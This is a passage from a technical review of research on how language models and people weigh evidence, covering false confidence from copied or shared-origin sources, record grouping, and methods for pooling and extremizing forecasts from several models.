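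Irrelevant text can also change a model's confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer science questions and state their confidence. With no supporting passage, GPT-3.5 was 85% confident on average. This rose to 94% with a helpful passage and fell to 71% with a passage taken from another question, which should have made no difference. The unrelated passage also lowered its accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-4o's confidence fell less, from 93% to 86%.

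When Kim and colleagues added contradictory sentences to the helpful passage, GPT-3.5 remained 95% confident. It was right about as often as with the clean passage, so ignoring the contradictions did no harm here. But the material was school-level science that the model may already have known, and the same confidence would be hard to justify on a question outside its knowledge. These models are from 2024, and the exact figures probably don't carry over to current ones.

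### Stated probabilities and computed updates

If models are unreliable at combining evidence, a developer could ask a model only how strong each piece is and add the results with ordinary code. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested this on real forecasting questions. Murphy's agent searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, it writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions that remain open. The model chooses the final probability by its own judgment, without a formula.

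For the comparison, Murphy replayed the same searches and had Gemini 3 Flash rate the results. In two separate calls, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical these results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. The code then calculated

final log-odds = prior log-odds + α × sum of ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite update. The number α scales all the updates. When α is 1, the code adds them in full, as the multiplicative pool does. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of about 1.9 to 1, which is modest evidence, but ten searches with those ratings would multiply to almost 600 to 1.

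That is far too much if the ten searches keep turning up the same few facts, and Murphy introduced α because the plain product over-counts dependent evidence. Trying different values on 80 questions, Murphy found that the best was never above 0.35. At that setting, ten searches count as 3.5 independent ones and the 600 to 1 shrinks to about 9 to 1. These are the results, converted to Brier scores:

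| Method | Best α | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only (the market price, or 50% if there was none) | – | 0.136 |
| Ratings of each search's full text | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Ratings of short summaries, in light of earlier evidence and the agent's notes | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Probability stated by the agent | – | 0.088 |

The agent's own probability was clearly best, even though Murphy gave the computed versions an advantage by choosing α on the same 80 questions. With the full text of each search, the best α was so close to zero that the ratings added almost nothing to the prior. Asking the model for the likelihood ratio itself, in a single call, worked even worse, producing exaggerated figures that often pointed in the wrong direction.

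Overlap between searches can't be the whole explanation. If the model rates each new result in light of everything it has already seen, a repeated fact should look equally typical under both outcomes and add nothing, so the updates should need no further discount. Yet the best α for such ratings was between 0 and 0.35. The model must have overstated the strength of the evidence, failed to take the earlier results into account, or both. Like an extremizing factor fitted to human forecasts, α doesn't separate these causes.

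Adding one update per search also makes it hard to reinterpret old evidence, because a sum of separate ratings has no step for connecting earlier findings. In one of Murphy's examples, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the agent reached 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it stayed there through several fruitless searches. Before submitting its forecast, it connected two things it had already noticed: the site's pages had an old-fashioned structure, and they used fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. It lowered its forecast to 28% without any new search result, and WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. This is a single favorable case, and the other four runs on the same question did not make the connection.

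In Shao and colleagues' test, by contrast, a short program with the true error rates and dependence between sources could get every answer exactly right. Murphy's code had only a model's impressions of web pages. An assistant that knows how accurate each source has been and which reports share an origin should let code do the calculation. If it has only search results, it would have to invent the numbers first, and Murphy's comparison suggests that a capable model forecasts better when it judges the evidence as a whole.

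## False confidence from documents with a common origin

A model that judges the evidence as a whole must account for shared origins without a formula. News and medicine are hard tests of this because many documents in both fields come from a few original sources.

### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* measured copying in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. A program broke the beginning of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared about 60% or more of their combined runs.

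The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 groups, which the researchers call chains, averaging three articles each. The share in the full collection is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of it and so left out copies of many articles.

The researchers then labeled 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs, both articles carried the same agency story. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material such as columns, eight reproduced a press release, and one was an article that another outlet had republished. The other 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Deleting such text beforehand removed nearly all the false matches and left the overall figure at 18.9%. An assistant that looked only for an agency's name could miss more than half of the real copying.

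The program recognized 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, their first line and the last 30% of their text. But when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it recognized none of the 600 results.

### How reprints change a model's judgment

The same researchers tested four models on false claims about invented people, so that none of the models could know the truth. The models were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, phi4 with 14 billion, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read one or more short reports and had to answer true or false. Unless the table gives a single outlet, the reports carried the names of different invented outlets. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

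| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reprints, all from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reprints, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

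Ideally, the second row would match the first, but Llama 3.2 and phi4 were far more likely to accept the claim after three reprints. The smaller increases for the two Gemini models could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to increase because it already accepted almost any single report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so repetition made them more likely to accept a claim without making them more accurate.

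These percentages measure how many claims a model accepted, not how confident it was in each. A model whose probability rose from 49% to 51% on every claim would go from accepting none to accepting all. The researchers partly addressed this by allowing the answer "unsure" in a second round. Phi4 still went from answering "true" for 33% of the false claims after one report to 96% after three reprints, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%. So the forced choice doesn't explain the effect, although these results don't show how much the models' probabilities changed.

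Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three reprints came from one outlet. Phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and repetition. More copies didn't always increase acceptance. With ten reprints, the rate fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, though phi4's drop was partly due to it sometimes running out of space before answering. A single discount for double counting would not correct either model.

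Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0% acceptance rate with the note is also a mistake, though it looks ideal. Three copies of a report are no weaker as evidence than the report itself, and the model had accepted 64% of the claims on the basis of one report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person, and it answered "unsure" to every claim when that option was available. It apparently took the note as a warning about the story, although the note was only about the number of sources. The opposite note, which falsely described the reprints as independent, did not clearly raise acceptance for any of the models.

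Reprints had less effect on claims that contradicted a model's existing knowledge. Phi4 accepted 7% of those claims with no report and 24% after three reprints. Repetition is therefore most dangerous on unfamiliar topics, which are also the ones an assistant is most likely to look up. The exact rates probably don't apply to current assistants, because all four models date from 2024 or 2025 and two of them are small.

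### Showing one report per chain

A note about shared sources did not help Llama 3.2 or phi4, so the researchers tried removing the copies before the model saw them. In this test, a judge model decided which claims another model should learn from a stream of news. The researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles. A program sorted the articles into chains, and the judge saw only the earliest report from each.

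To catch reworded copies, the program also compared names, numbers, dates and quotations. If fewer than 40% of these were new, it treated the later article as a copy of the earlier one. This test misses most natural reports derived from a shared source, but it works much better on articles that a language model has reworded. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted:

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
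|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, reprinted | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for reprints overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same program to find those chains. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. The benefits were smaller in an earlier simulation with all four judges, which used only the test for similar wording. In that simulation, showing one report per chain lowered acceptance of reprinted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average.

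With real articles, removing the copies lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2 because repetition had also led it to accept more true claims. When the false claims came from reprints, removing the copies still reduced the share of accepted claims that were false, from 36% to 9% for Llama 3.2 and from 27% to 6% for phi4.

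The method doesn't help with colluding outlets, because they don't copy each other and the program correctly finds two chains. In this case, Llama 3.2 accepted as many lies as before but fewer true claims, so the share of its accepted claims that were false rose from 23% to 30%.

A simple rule of accepting any claim with two separate chains behind it could not replace a judge. It accepted 99% of the colluding lies but only half of the true claims, since the other half had only one origin.

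Another weakness is that the program can miss copies. If it catches each of ten copies with 92% probability and its misses are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one copy is counted as a second source. In practice, misses may be less damaging because they tend to involve copies of the same article. When phi4 reworded each of 20 articles ten times, the program missed 6% of the copies. If those misses had been independent, the program would have missed at least one copy for 46% of the articles, but this happened for only 15%.

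### Two papers from one clinical trial

Medical papers are harder to handle because a second paper from the same trial usually adds new information, such as longer follow-up or results for a subgroup. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of a study and keep the useful information from each.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* tested whether models make this connection when they combine evidence. In one example, about the migraine prevention drug erenumab, the initial evidence is the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. The additional evidence is either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main paper from ARISE, a separate trial.

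In one kind of call, the model received both candidate papers and had to choose the one that came from an independent study. In another, it received the initial evidence and one additional paper, and had to assess the claim and mark a box if the evidence contained independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all 10 calls. Yet when it assessed the evidence, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5 calls. The researchers found the same result for an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug. Exact repeats and empty updates did not mislead GPT-5.5 in any of 45 calls. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, but discounting repetitions does not prevent a model from counting the same patients twice when they appear in two different papers.

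The number of cases is very small. The study had 14 groups of papers, called clinical families, but most tested other problems, such as whether a trial's patients matched the claim. Only three of the original families tested shared origin alone, and a follow-up added two more. GPT-5.5 answered these few examples consistently across repeated calls, so its 15 errors in 15 calls count as only three cases. Because the researchers chose the families deliberately, the results don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary medical questions.

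In the two follow-up families, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5 made the error in 4 of 5 calls. When given study identifiers and told to combine papers from the same trial, it stopped making the error in both families and still counted the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error in every call, with or without the instruction.

GPT-5.5 gave its two seemingly contradictory answers in separate calls, to different questions. The comparison included an instruction to look for an independent study, while in the assessment the model had to think of the issue itself. So GPT-5.5 may have failed to check the papers' origins when it assessed the evidence, rather than checking them and ignoring the result. A further test on the kidney drug supports this explanation. When the researchers told the model that the papers shared a trial, or gave it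 a general rule for such papers, it stopped making the error. Qwen3-4B kept making the error even with that information, so it must have had trouble using it.

The box also doesn't measure how much confidence the second paper added. Suppose a drug has a 25% prior chance of working, and one trial multiplies the odds by six, which raises the probability to 67%. A second, independent trial of the same strength would raise it to 92%. A follow-up paper from the first trial might reasonably add a fifth as much evidence as the main paper, for a probability of 74%. A model could wrongly mark the box and still arrive at 74%, or leave it blank and arrive at 92%. The researchers would have needed to compare the model's probabilities with correct ones to measure false confidence directly.

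### How a system divides its text

A search system has to divide the text it finds into records before a model reads it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that how the text is divided can change the model's answer, even when the words stay the same.

Liu and colleagues took 160 words from a document that supported one side of a disputed question and presented them either as one record or as four records of 40 words. They then measured the probability a model assigned to a prepared answer on that side, relative to one on the other side. Across four small open-weight models, splitting the text into four records raised this probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. In the reverse test, they took 40 words from each of four separate sources. Merging these into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

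Treating four records as four sources is somewhat reasonable, so the false confidence comes partly from the system that divided the text. Formatting also explains some of the effect. Four records need more headings and labels than one, and when Liu and colleagues kept the headings, labels and total length the same, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points. All 16 were in the expected direction, but only 12 were clearly different from zero.

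The direction of the effect was less predictable in a test with invented products. Splitting one marketing brief into four records made Phi-4-mini 27 points more favorable to the product but Mistral 7B 4 points less favorable. The order of the text could matter even more. Four records from separate sources influenced Qwen3-8B 41 points more than one merged record when the text was in its original order, but 50 points less when the order was reversed. A developer therefore can't correct for the splitting with one fixed discount.

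Keeping only one short passage from each source would also be a mistake. Showing 160 words from a document in a single record, instead of 40, raised the probability by 3 to 30 points. Some increase is reasonable, because the extra passages may contain new arguments. Liu and colleagues recommend removing exact copies, keeping distinct passages from the same source together, and limiting each source's total weight.

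### Which cues models use

More recent models can be much better at ignoring repetition. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on fictional disputes, such as where an object was at a certain time. The scenarios stated who had made each observation and who had only passed it on. The researchers first repeated a report, then had another speaker relay the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. The table shows how far each step changed the models' choices from the step before, in percentage points:

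| Model | Report repeated | Another speaker relays it | Second observation is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |

Ideally, only the last step would change a model's choices. GPT-5.4 came close, but the first two steps together moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices as much as the last one did. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved in the opposite direction when a report was merely repeated. These models had an easier task than an assistant reading the news, because the text stated where each report came from.

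Another test distinguished recognizing a cue from using it. Two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other had been right in four of eight. On questions with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin flip, so the model should side with the more accurate source. If their track records are swapped, the model should switch sides.

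GPT-6 Sol always changed sides when the sources' records were exchanged. The exchange changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 points and Qwen3.8-27B's not at all, although GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time and Qwen3.8-27B did so 99.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 was excellent at discounting shared origins but poor at using a source's record. A model can also use a cue in one setting and not in another. When Zhang and colleagues varied source records, clarity and shared origin together, shared origin changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, perhaps because the records already determined most of its answers.

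*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap in how models treat the contents of a report. In its main example, four people in a workplace chat estimate what share of customers a company will keep. One disagrees with the rest and gives a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. With that many customers, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

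All six models noticed this at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure only 12% to 29% of the time, and even when they did, they still endorsed the source in about half to three quarters of cases. Across all examples, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased the source's influence 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

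Giving the models a list of exact statistical checks had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 means that it adopted this source's estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but also that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley's description of this as blanket skepticism is too harsh for Opus, because the influence of the impossible statistics fell further. Still, giving less weight to sound evidence is a drawback.

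Warnings about copied sources can do the same harm. Shao and colleagues cite another study, *Copies or Sources?*, in which statements about where documents came from reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That is at most about 3 percentage points, far less than the harm from Shao and colleagues' own count-once instruction when reports were independent.

### The same gap in people

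People also treat related evidence as if it were independent. Economists call this correlation neglect, the subject of Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation neglect in belief formation* (2019). In *The illusion of consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil studied cases where many sources agree but depend on one another. According to *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024), that work found that people rely too much on such a consensus even when they clearly understand that it deserves less weight.

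Strittmatter and colleagues ran their own test with 80 people. In one scenario, a patient has a 10% chance of having a tumor. A novice doctor who is right 80% of the time and a senior doctor who is right 95% of the time both examine the patient and report a tumor. The second doctor either has or hasn't read the first doctor's report. A second scenario was similar but concerned a crime.

On average, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 out of 100 if the second expert had read the first report and 11 if not, so they clearly noticed the difference. But they put the probability that the patient had a tumor or the suspect was guilty at an average of 84% in the dependent case and 87% in the independent case, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

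If the reports are independent, the novice's report multiplies the odds by 4 and the senior expert's by 19, so the right answer is 89%. If the second expert only copied the first, the right answer is 68% when the senior expert went first and 31% when the novice did. Participants didn't think the second expert had simply copied, so the right answer for them was between the figures for copying and independence. Their answer of 84% was still close to the figure for full independence. Participants who saw more dependence updated less on the second report, but this explained only about 4% of the variation in updates.

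A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. One expert had already blamed arson. Participants could choose to hear from a second expert who had read the first report or from one who had not. Most preferred the independent expert, except when both candidates worked for different companies from the first expert and examined different evidence. But when participants read the reports, they did not update more on the independent one.

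Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have contributed to this. Every participant read both experts' reports and had to imagine they hadn't seen the dependent one when they judged the independent one.

People sometimes account for dependence. Strittmatter and colleagues describe an earlier study by Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in which participants gave more weight to agreement between independent investigators. But when one investigator was more reliable than the other, participants took reliability into account and largely neglected dependence, which suggests that people find it hard to adjust for both at once.

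### Getting from recognition to use

In the studies of GPT-5.5 and of human judgment, the researchers asked one question about how the sources were related and another about what the evidence showed. To answer the second question correctly, a person or model has to remember to ask the first and work out what its answer implies. People seem to do better when the task makes them take these steps separately. Strittmatter and colleagues cite research by Schum and Martin (1982), in which people double counted redundant evidence when they summarized it in one number, but were sensitive to the redundancy when they made more detailed estimates.

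Zhang and colleagues tested which kinds of help have this effect by giving three Qwen models extra material that contained no new evidence. Without this material, exchanging the two sources' records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1 point. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised this to 26 points. Organizing those facts as a ledger made no further difference, but adding a general principle for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points.

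The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records when given the same principle, but its response to whether two reports had separate origins rose from 36 to 58 points. The same instruction can therefore improve the use of one cue in one model and a different cue in another, so a developer can't assume that an instruction that improves the use of source records will also prevent double counting.

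One way to test whether a model accounts for a shared origin is to ask it for a probability based on one report, then ask again in a new conversation that includes the report, an exact copy, and an accurate note that the second document is a copy. This is a better test than asking whether the documents share an origin, which won't show whether the model uses the answer in its estimate. The two probabilities should be the same. If the second is higher, the model has counted the copy as evidence, as phi4 did in the experiment with invented people. If it is lower, the model has treated the note as a reason to distrust the original report, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the same experiment.

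## Pooling forecasts from several models or sub-agents

A system that collects forecasts from several models or sub-agents usually controls what each one reads. It therefore has more information about how its sources are related than someone comparing news articles does, and it can use that information to choose a pooling rule.

### Four kinds of pool

The simplest pool consists of repeated runs of one model on the same evidence. The runs differ because text generation is partly random. Averaging five runs removes 80% of the variance from this randomness, and averaging ten removes 90%. Averaging does not remove mistakes that the model makes in every run.

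There is little reason to extremize an average of several runs of the same model, since all the runs have read the same evidence. Extremizing slightly can still be right if single runs are calibrated. Each forecast is then hedged to allow for its own random error, and averaging reduces that error, so the average needs less hedging. But if random variation makes up 10% of a single run's error variance, any number of runs is worth at most 1.11 independent sources, so the extremizing factor d should not exceed 1.11.

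When runs search separately, they also differ in what they find. Suppose ten runs forecast whether a merger will go through. Nine find the same news stories and report 60%. The tenth finds a filing in which the regulator withdraws its main objection, and reports 95%. Averaging the log-odds gives 66%, and multiplying that average by 1.73 gives 76%. Both figures are too low if the filing is what it seems, and too high if the tenth run has misread an old document. Averaging reduces the influence of any single run, whether it made a mistake or found something the others missed. Extremizing has some justification because the runs may hold separate information, and the right amount depends on how often their searches turn up different facts.

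A third option is to give the same evidence to different models. Averaging then also removes mistakes peculiar to one model, but not errors in the documents or mistakes the models share, perhaps because their training data is similar. How far to extremize depends on how correlated the models' errors are. For two equally accurate, calibrated models, the effective-number formula gives a d of 1.05 if the correlation is 0.9, and 1.67 if it is 0.2.

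The case for extremizing is strongest when each agent receives separate evidence. Suppose a supplier has a 20% prior chance of failing. One sub-agent reads its accounts, another its payment records and a third its court filings, and each reports 40%. The average is 40%, but adding the three updates in log odds gives 83%. The designer can help make this sum correct by giving all the agents the same prior and keeping them from seeing one another's answers. But if they all run on one model, they may misjudge evidence in the same way. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the three reports count as about 1.9 independent ones, and the combined forecast falls to 61%.

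### Ten runs that search separately

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs that runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on a question. Each run writes its own search queries, adjusts them based on what it finds, and gives a probability. Another language model call, the supervisor, then examines the ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

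The researchers compared several ways of combining the runs on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reasons over the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
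| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The choice among the mean, the trimmed mean and the median hardly mattered. Averaging lowers the Brier score by exactly the variance among the forecasts, so a gain of 0.0042 implies the runs typically differed from their mean by about 6.5 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, an unlimited number of runs would lower the score by only about another 0.0005, so ten are nearly enough. In a separate test on 1,610 harder questions, the score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly between five and 15.

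A supervisor that only reasoned over the forecasts did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. In the merger example, such a supervisor would receive one forecast of 95% and could not check whether the filing was genuine.

The supervisor that did better than the mean listed the points on which the runs disagreed, searched for information that might settle them, and gave a new forecast with a confidence rating. The system used the new forecast only if the rating was "high" and otherwise kept the mean. The gain of 0.0015 was small, and some of it may have come from doing more searches. Because the supervisor has read all ten forecasts, adding its answer to the pool as an eleventh would count those forecasts twice.

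### What the final rescaling corrects

The system's last step is Platt scaling, a common way to correct the probabilities that a machine-learning model produces. Alur and colleagues used this version:

rescaled probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. They set a to √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. This version has no intercept, so it extremizes away from 50%, with a d of 1.73.

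The rescaling lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging ten runs produced. However, the researchers also give 0.1076 as the complete system's score, which may include the supervisor's work. If it does, the rescaling itself lowered the score only from 0.1125 to 0.1076. Extremizing the log-odds of the ten forecasts without a supervisor gave a score of 0.1085. The median forecast of human superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, and the difference between that and 0.1076 could be due to chance.

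Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor is 1.62 for ten forecasters and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. It pushes the pooled forecast away from the prior, so using 1.73 to push away from 50% is better understood as a rule of thumb that worked on these questions.

Extremizing probably worked because single runs of o3 stay too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues quote a run that forecast whether a swimming world record would survive another month. The run calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. After listing an upcoming competition and other small risks, it cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". The researchers suspect that training on human feedback causes this hedging. Changing the prompt did little to remove it.

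Averaging can't correct a bias that all the runs share. Suppose ten runs read identical evidence that supports 81%, and each reports 70%. Their average is 70%, and rescaling raises it to 81%. The correction is right even though the runs had no separate information, and it would have worked equally well on one run. So the gain from rescaling doesn't show that the runs found different evidence.

Rescaling single runs too would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If the best factor were 1.5 for one run and 1.65 for the average of ten, pooling would account for only a factor of 1.1, which would cover both the removal of random error and any separate information. A researcher could distinguish those two effects by comparing runs that search separately with runs that all receive the results of one search. The study reports neither comparison. The best factor for the superforecasters'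 median was 1.72, almost the same as the value chosen for o3. People and models may have needed similar corrections for different reasons, or bolder forecasts may have scored better on these questions regardless of who made them.

### Why a weaker model can add more

When a pool has room for one more forecast, adding the most accurate model available is the best choice for yes-or-no answers if the models' errors are independent, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. If the errors are related, a less accurate model can be a better addition.

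Suppose model A's forecasts have an error variance of 1. Model B is just as accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with A's. Model C is weaker, with a variance of 1.5, but the correlation is only 0.2. The error variance of an equal average of two forecasts is

(v₁ + v₂ + 2 × covariance) / 4

This is 0.95 for A and B, a 5% reduction, and 0.75 for A and C, a 25% reduction. Model B mostly makes the same mistakes as A, while C's mistakes are larger but often in the opposite direction, so they partly cancel A's.

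Related errors also limit how accurate a very large pool can be. Turkmen and colleagues treat each answer as depending partly on a difficulty that all the models share. If every model is right 80% of the time and half of the variation comes from the shared difficulty, even a pool of unlimited size will be wrong on about 12% of questions. If 80% of the variation is shared, the pool will be wrong on 17%, hardly better than a single model's 20%.

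Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best pool of five forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They researched each question in advance and gave every model the same text, so this tested different models on the same evidence. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They scored each pool's average forecast on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

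The best pool took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best pool of the remaining models. Removing Grok worsened the score by about 1.7 points and removing the trained model by about 0.6, while removing Gemini or GPT-5 worsened it by less than 0.1. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of Gemini and GPT-5, which were largely interchangeable.

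These differences are small for 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best pool and scored it on the same questions. They give no confidence intervals and say the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Their search allowed at most three of the five forecasts to come from any one model, so it could not have picked a pool made up of a single model. But mixtures still did better when they varied the weights continuously. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7.

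### Fitted weights and what they measure

If past outcomes are available, an aggregator can fit a weight for each model instead of choosing which models to include. Some of the best weights may be negative. Suppose model A again has an error variance of 1, model D has an error variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best combination takes 4/3 of A's forecast and subtracts 1/3 of D's, which lowers the error variance to 0.8. D tends to miss in the same direction as A but by more, so subtracting part of D's forecast cancels some of A's error.

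Such weights are sensitive to changes in the correlation. If an update to D lowers it to 0.3, the same combination has an error variance of 1.69, much higher than that of A alone.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, pooled forecasts from 15 models without search access, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several small open-weight models. Douven fitted the models' weights by logistic regression on 160 older questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and tested them on 94 questions that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Models with less correlated errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while accuracy made almost no difference. The correlation between the size of a model's weight and its independence was 0.48, which could be chance with only 15 models.

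The fitted weights lowered the Brier score from 0.313 for the plain average to 0.241. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so about seven eighths of the improvement was possible without using the models' forecasts at all. Douven also found a simple formula, based on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, that scored 0.243. The formula can only give answers between 27% and 73%, so avoiding extreme forecasts must account for much of its advantage over the average.

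The plain average ranked true statements above false ones no more often than chance, so it contained no signal worth extremizing. The logarithmic pool, which tends to give more extreme answers than the average of probabilities, did even worse. A pool of 15 models can be confidently wrong when none of them has the information the question requires.

In a larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group, they identified the most accurate model and then tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted weights on half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

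| Rule for combining two weaker models | Groups where some pair equaled or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Fitted weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Average of probabilities | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.12 | 9 of 16 | 3.9% |

The count of groups is a lenient measure, because a group contains about 70 pairs on average and needs only one to succeed. The researchers also identified the successful pairs from the test results. The last column is more relevant to someone choosing a pair in advance, and it shows that even the best rule usually failed. Adding more models barely helped. With fitted weights on probabilities, 11 groups succeeded using pairs, 12 using sets of three, and 11 using sets of four or five.

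The first rule's advantage may also have little to do with pooling. Its weights don't have to add up to 1, so it can lower every forecast. In one group, the best pair had weights of 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4o, which would turn two reports of 60% into 40%. In a group of finance questions, the second model's weight was zero to four decimal places, so the rule simply cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probabilities almost in half. It scored 0.201, against 0.247 for the group's best model. A rule that multiplies log-odds around 50% can't lower every forecast this way.

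Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting single models would be enough. They fitted a slope and a shift to each weaker model's log-odds. A corrected model equaled or beat the best model in 7 of the 16 groups, while pairs did so in 11. A corrected model equaled the best pair in only two groups. Pooling therefore seems to add something, although the comparison favored pairs because there were far more of them than single models to choose from.

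### Direct tests of extremizing

Only two of these studies applied a fixed extremizing factor, and both factors moved forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found a clear benefit from a factor of 1.73 on ten runs of one model. In Peng and colleagues' test, 44 pairs beat the best model with a factor of 1.12, compared with 52 using the plain average of log-odds. That count is a crude measure because it doesn't show whether a pair's score improved.

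Aitchison and colleagues tested only weighted averages of probabilities, and kept every answer between 5% and 95%. Douven's regression could make forecasts more or less extreme, but it changed the models' weights at the same time. None of these studies extremized away from a separate prior for each question, and none deliberately divided the evidence among agents, which is where the argument for extremizing is strongest.

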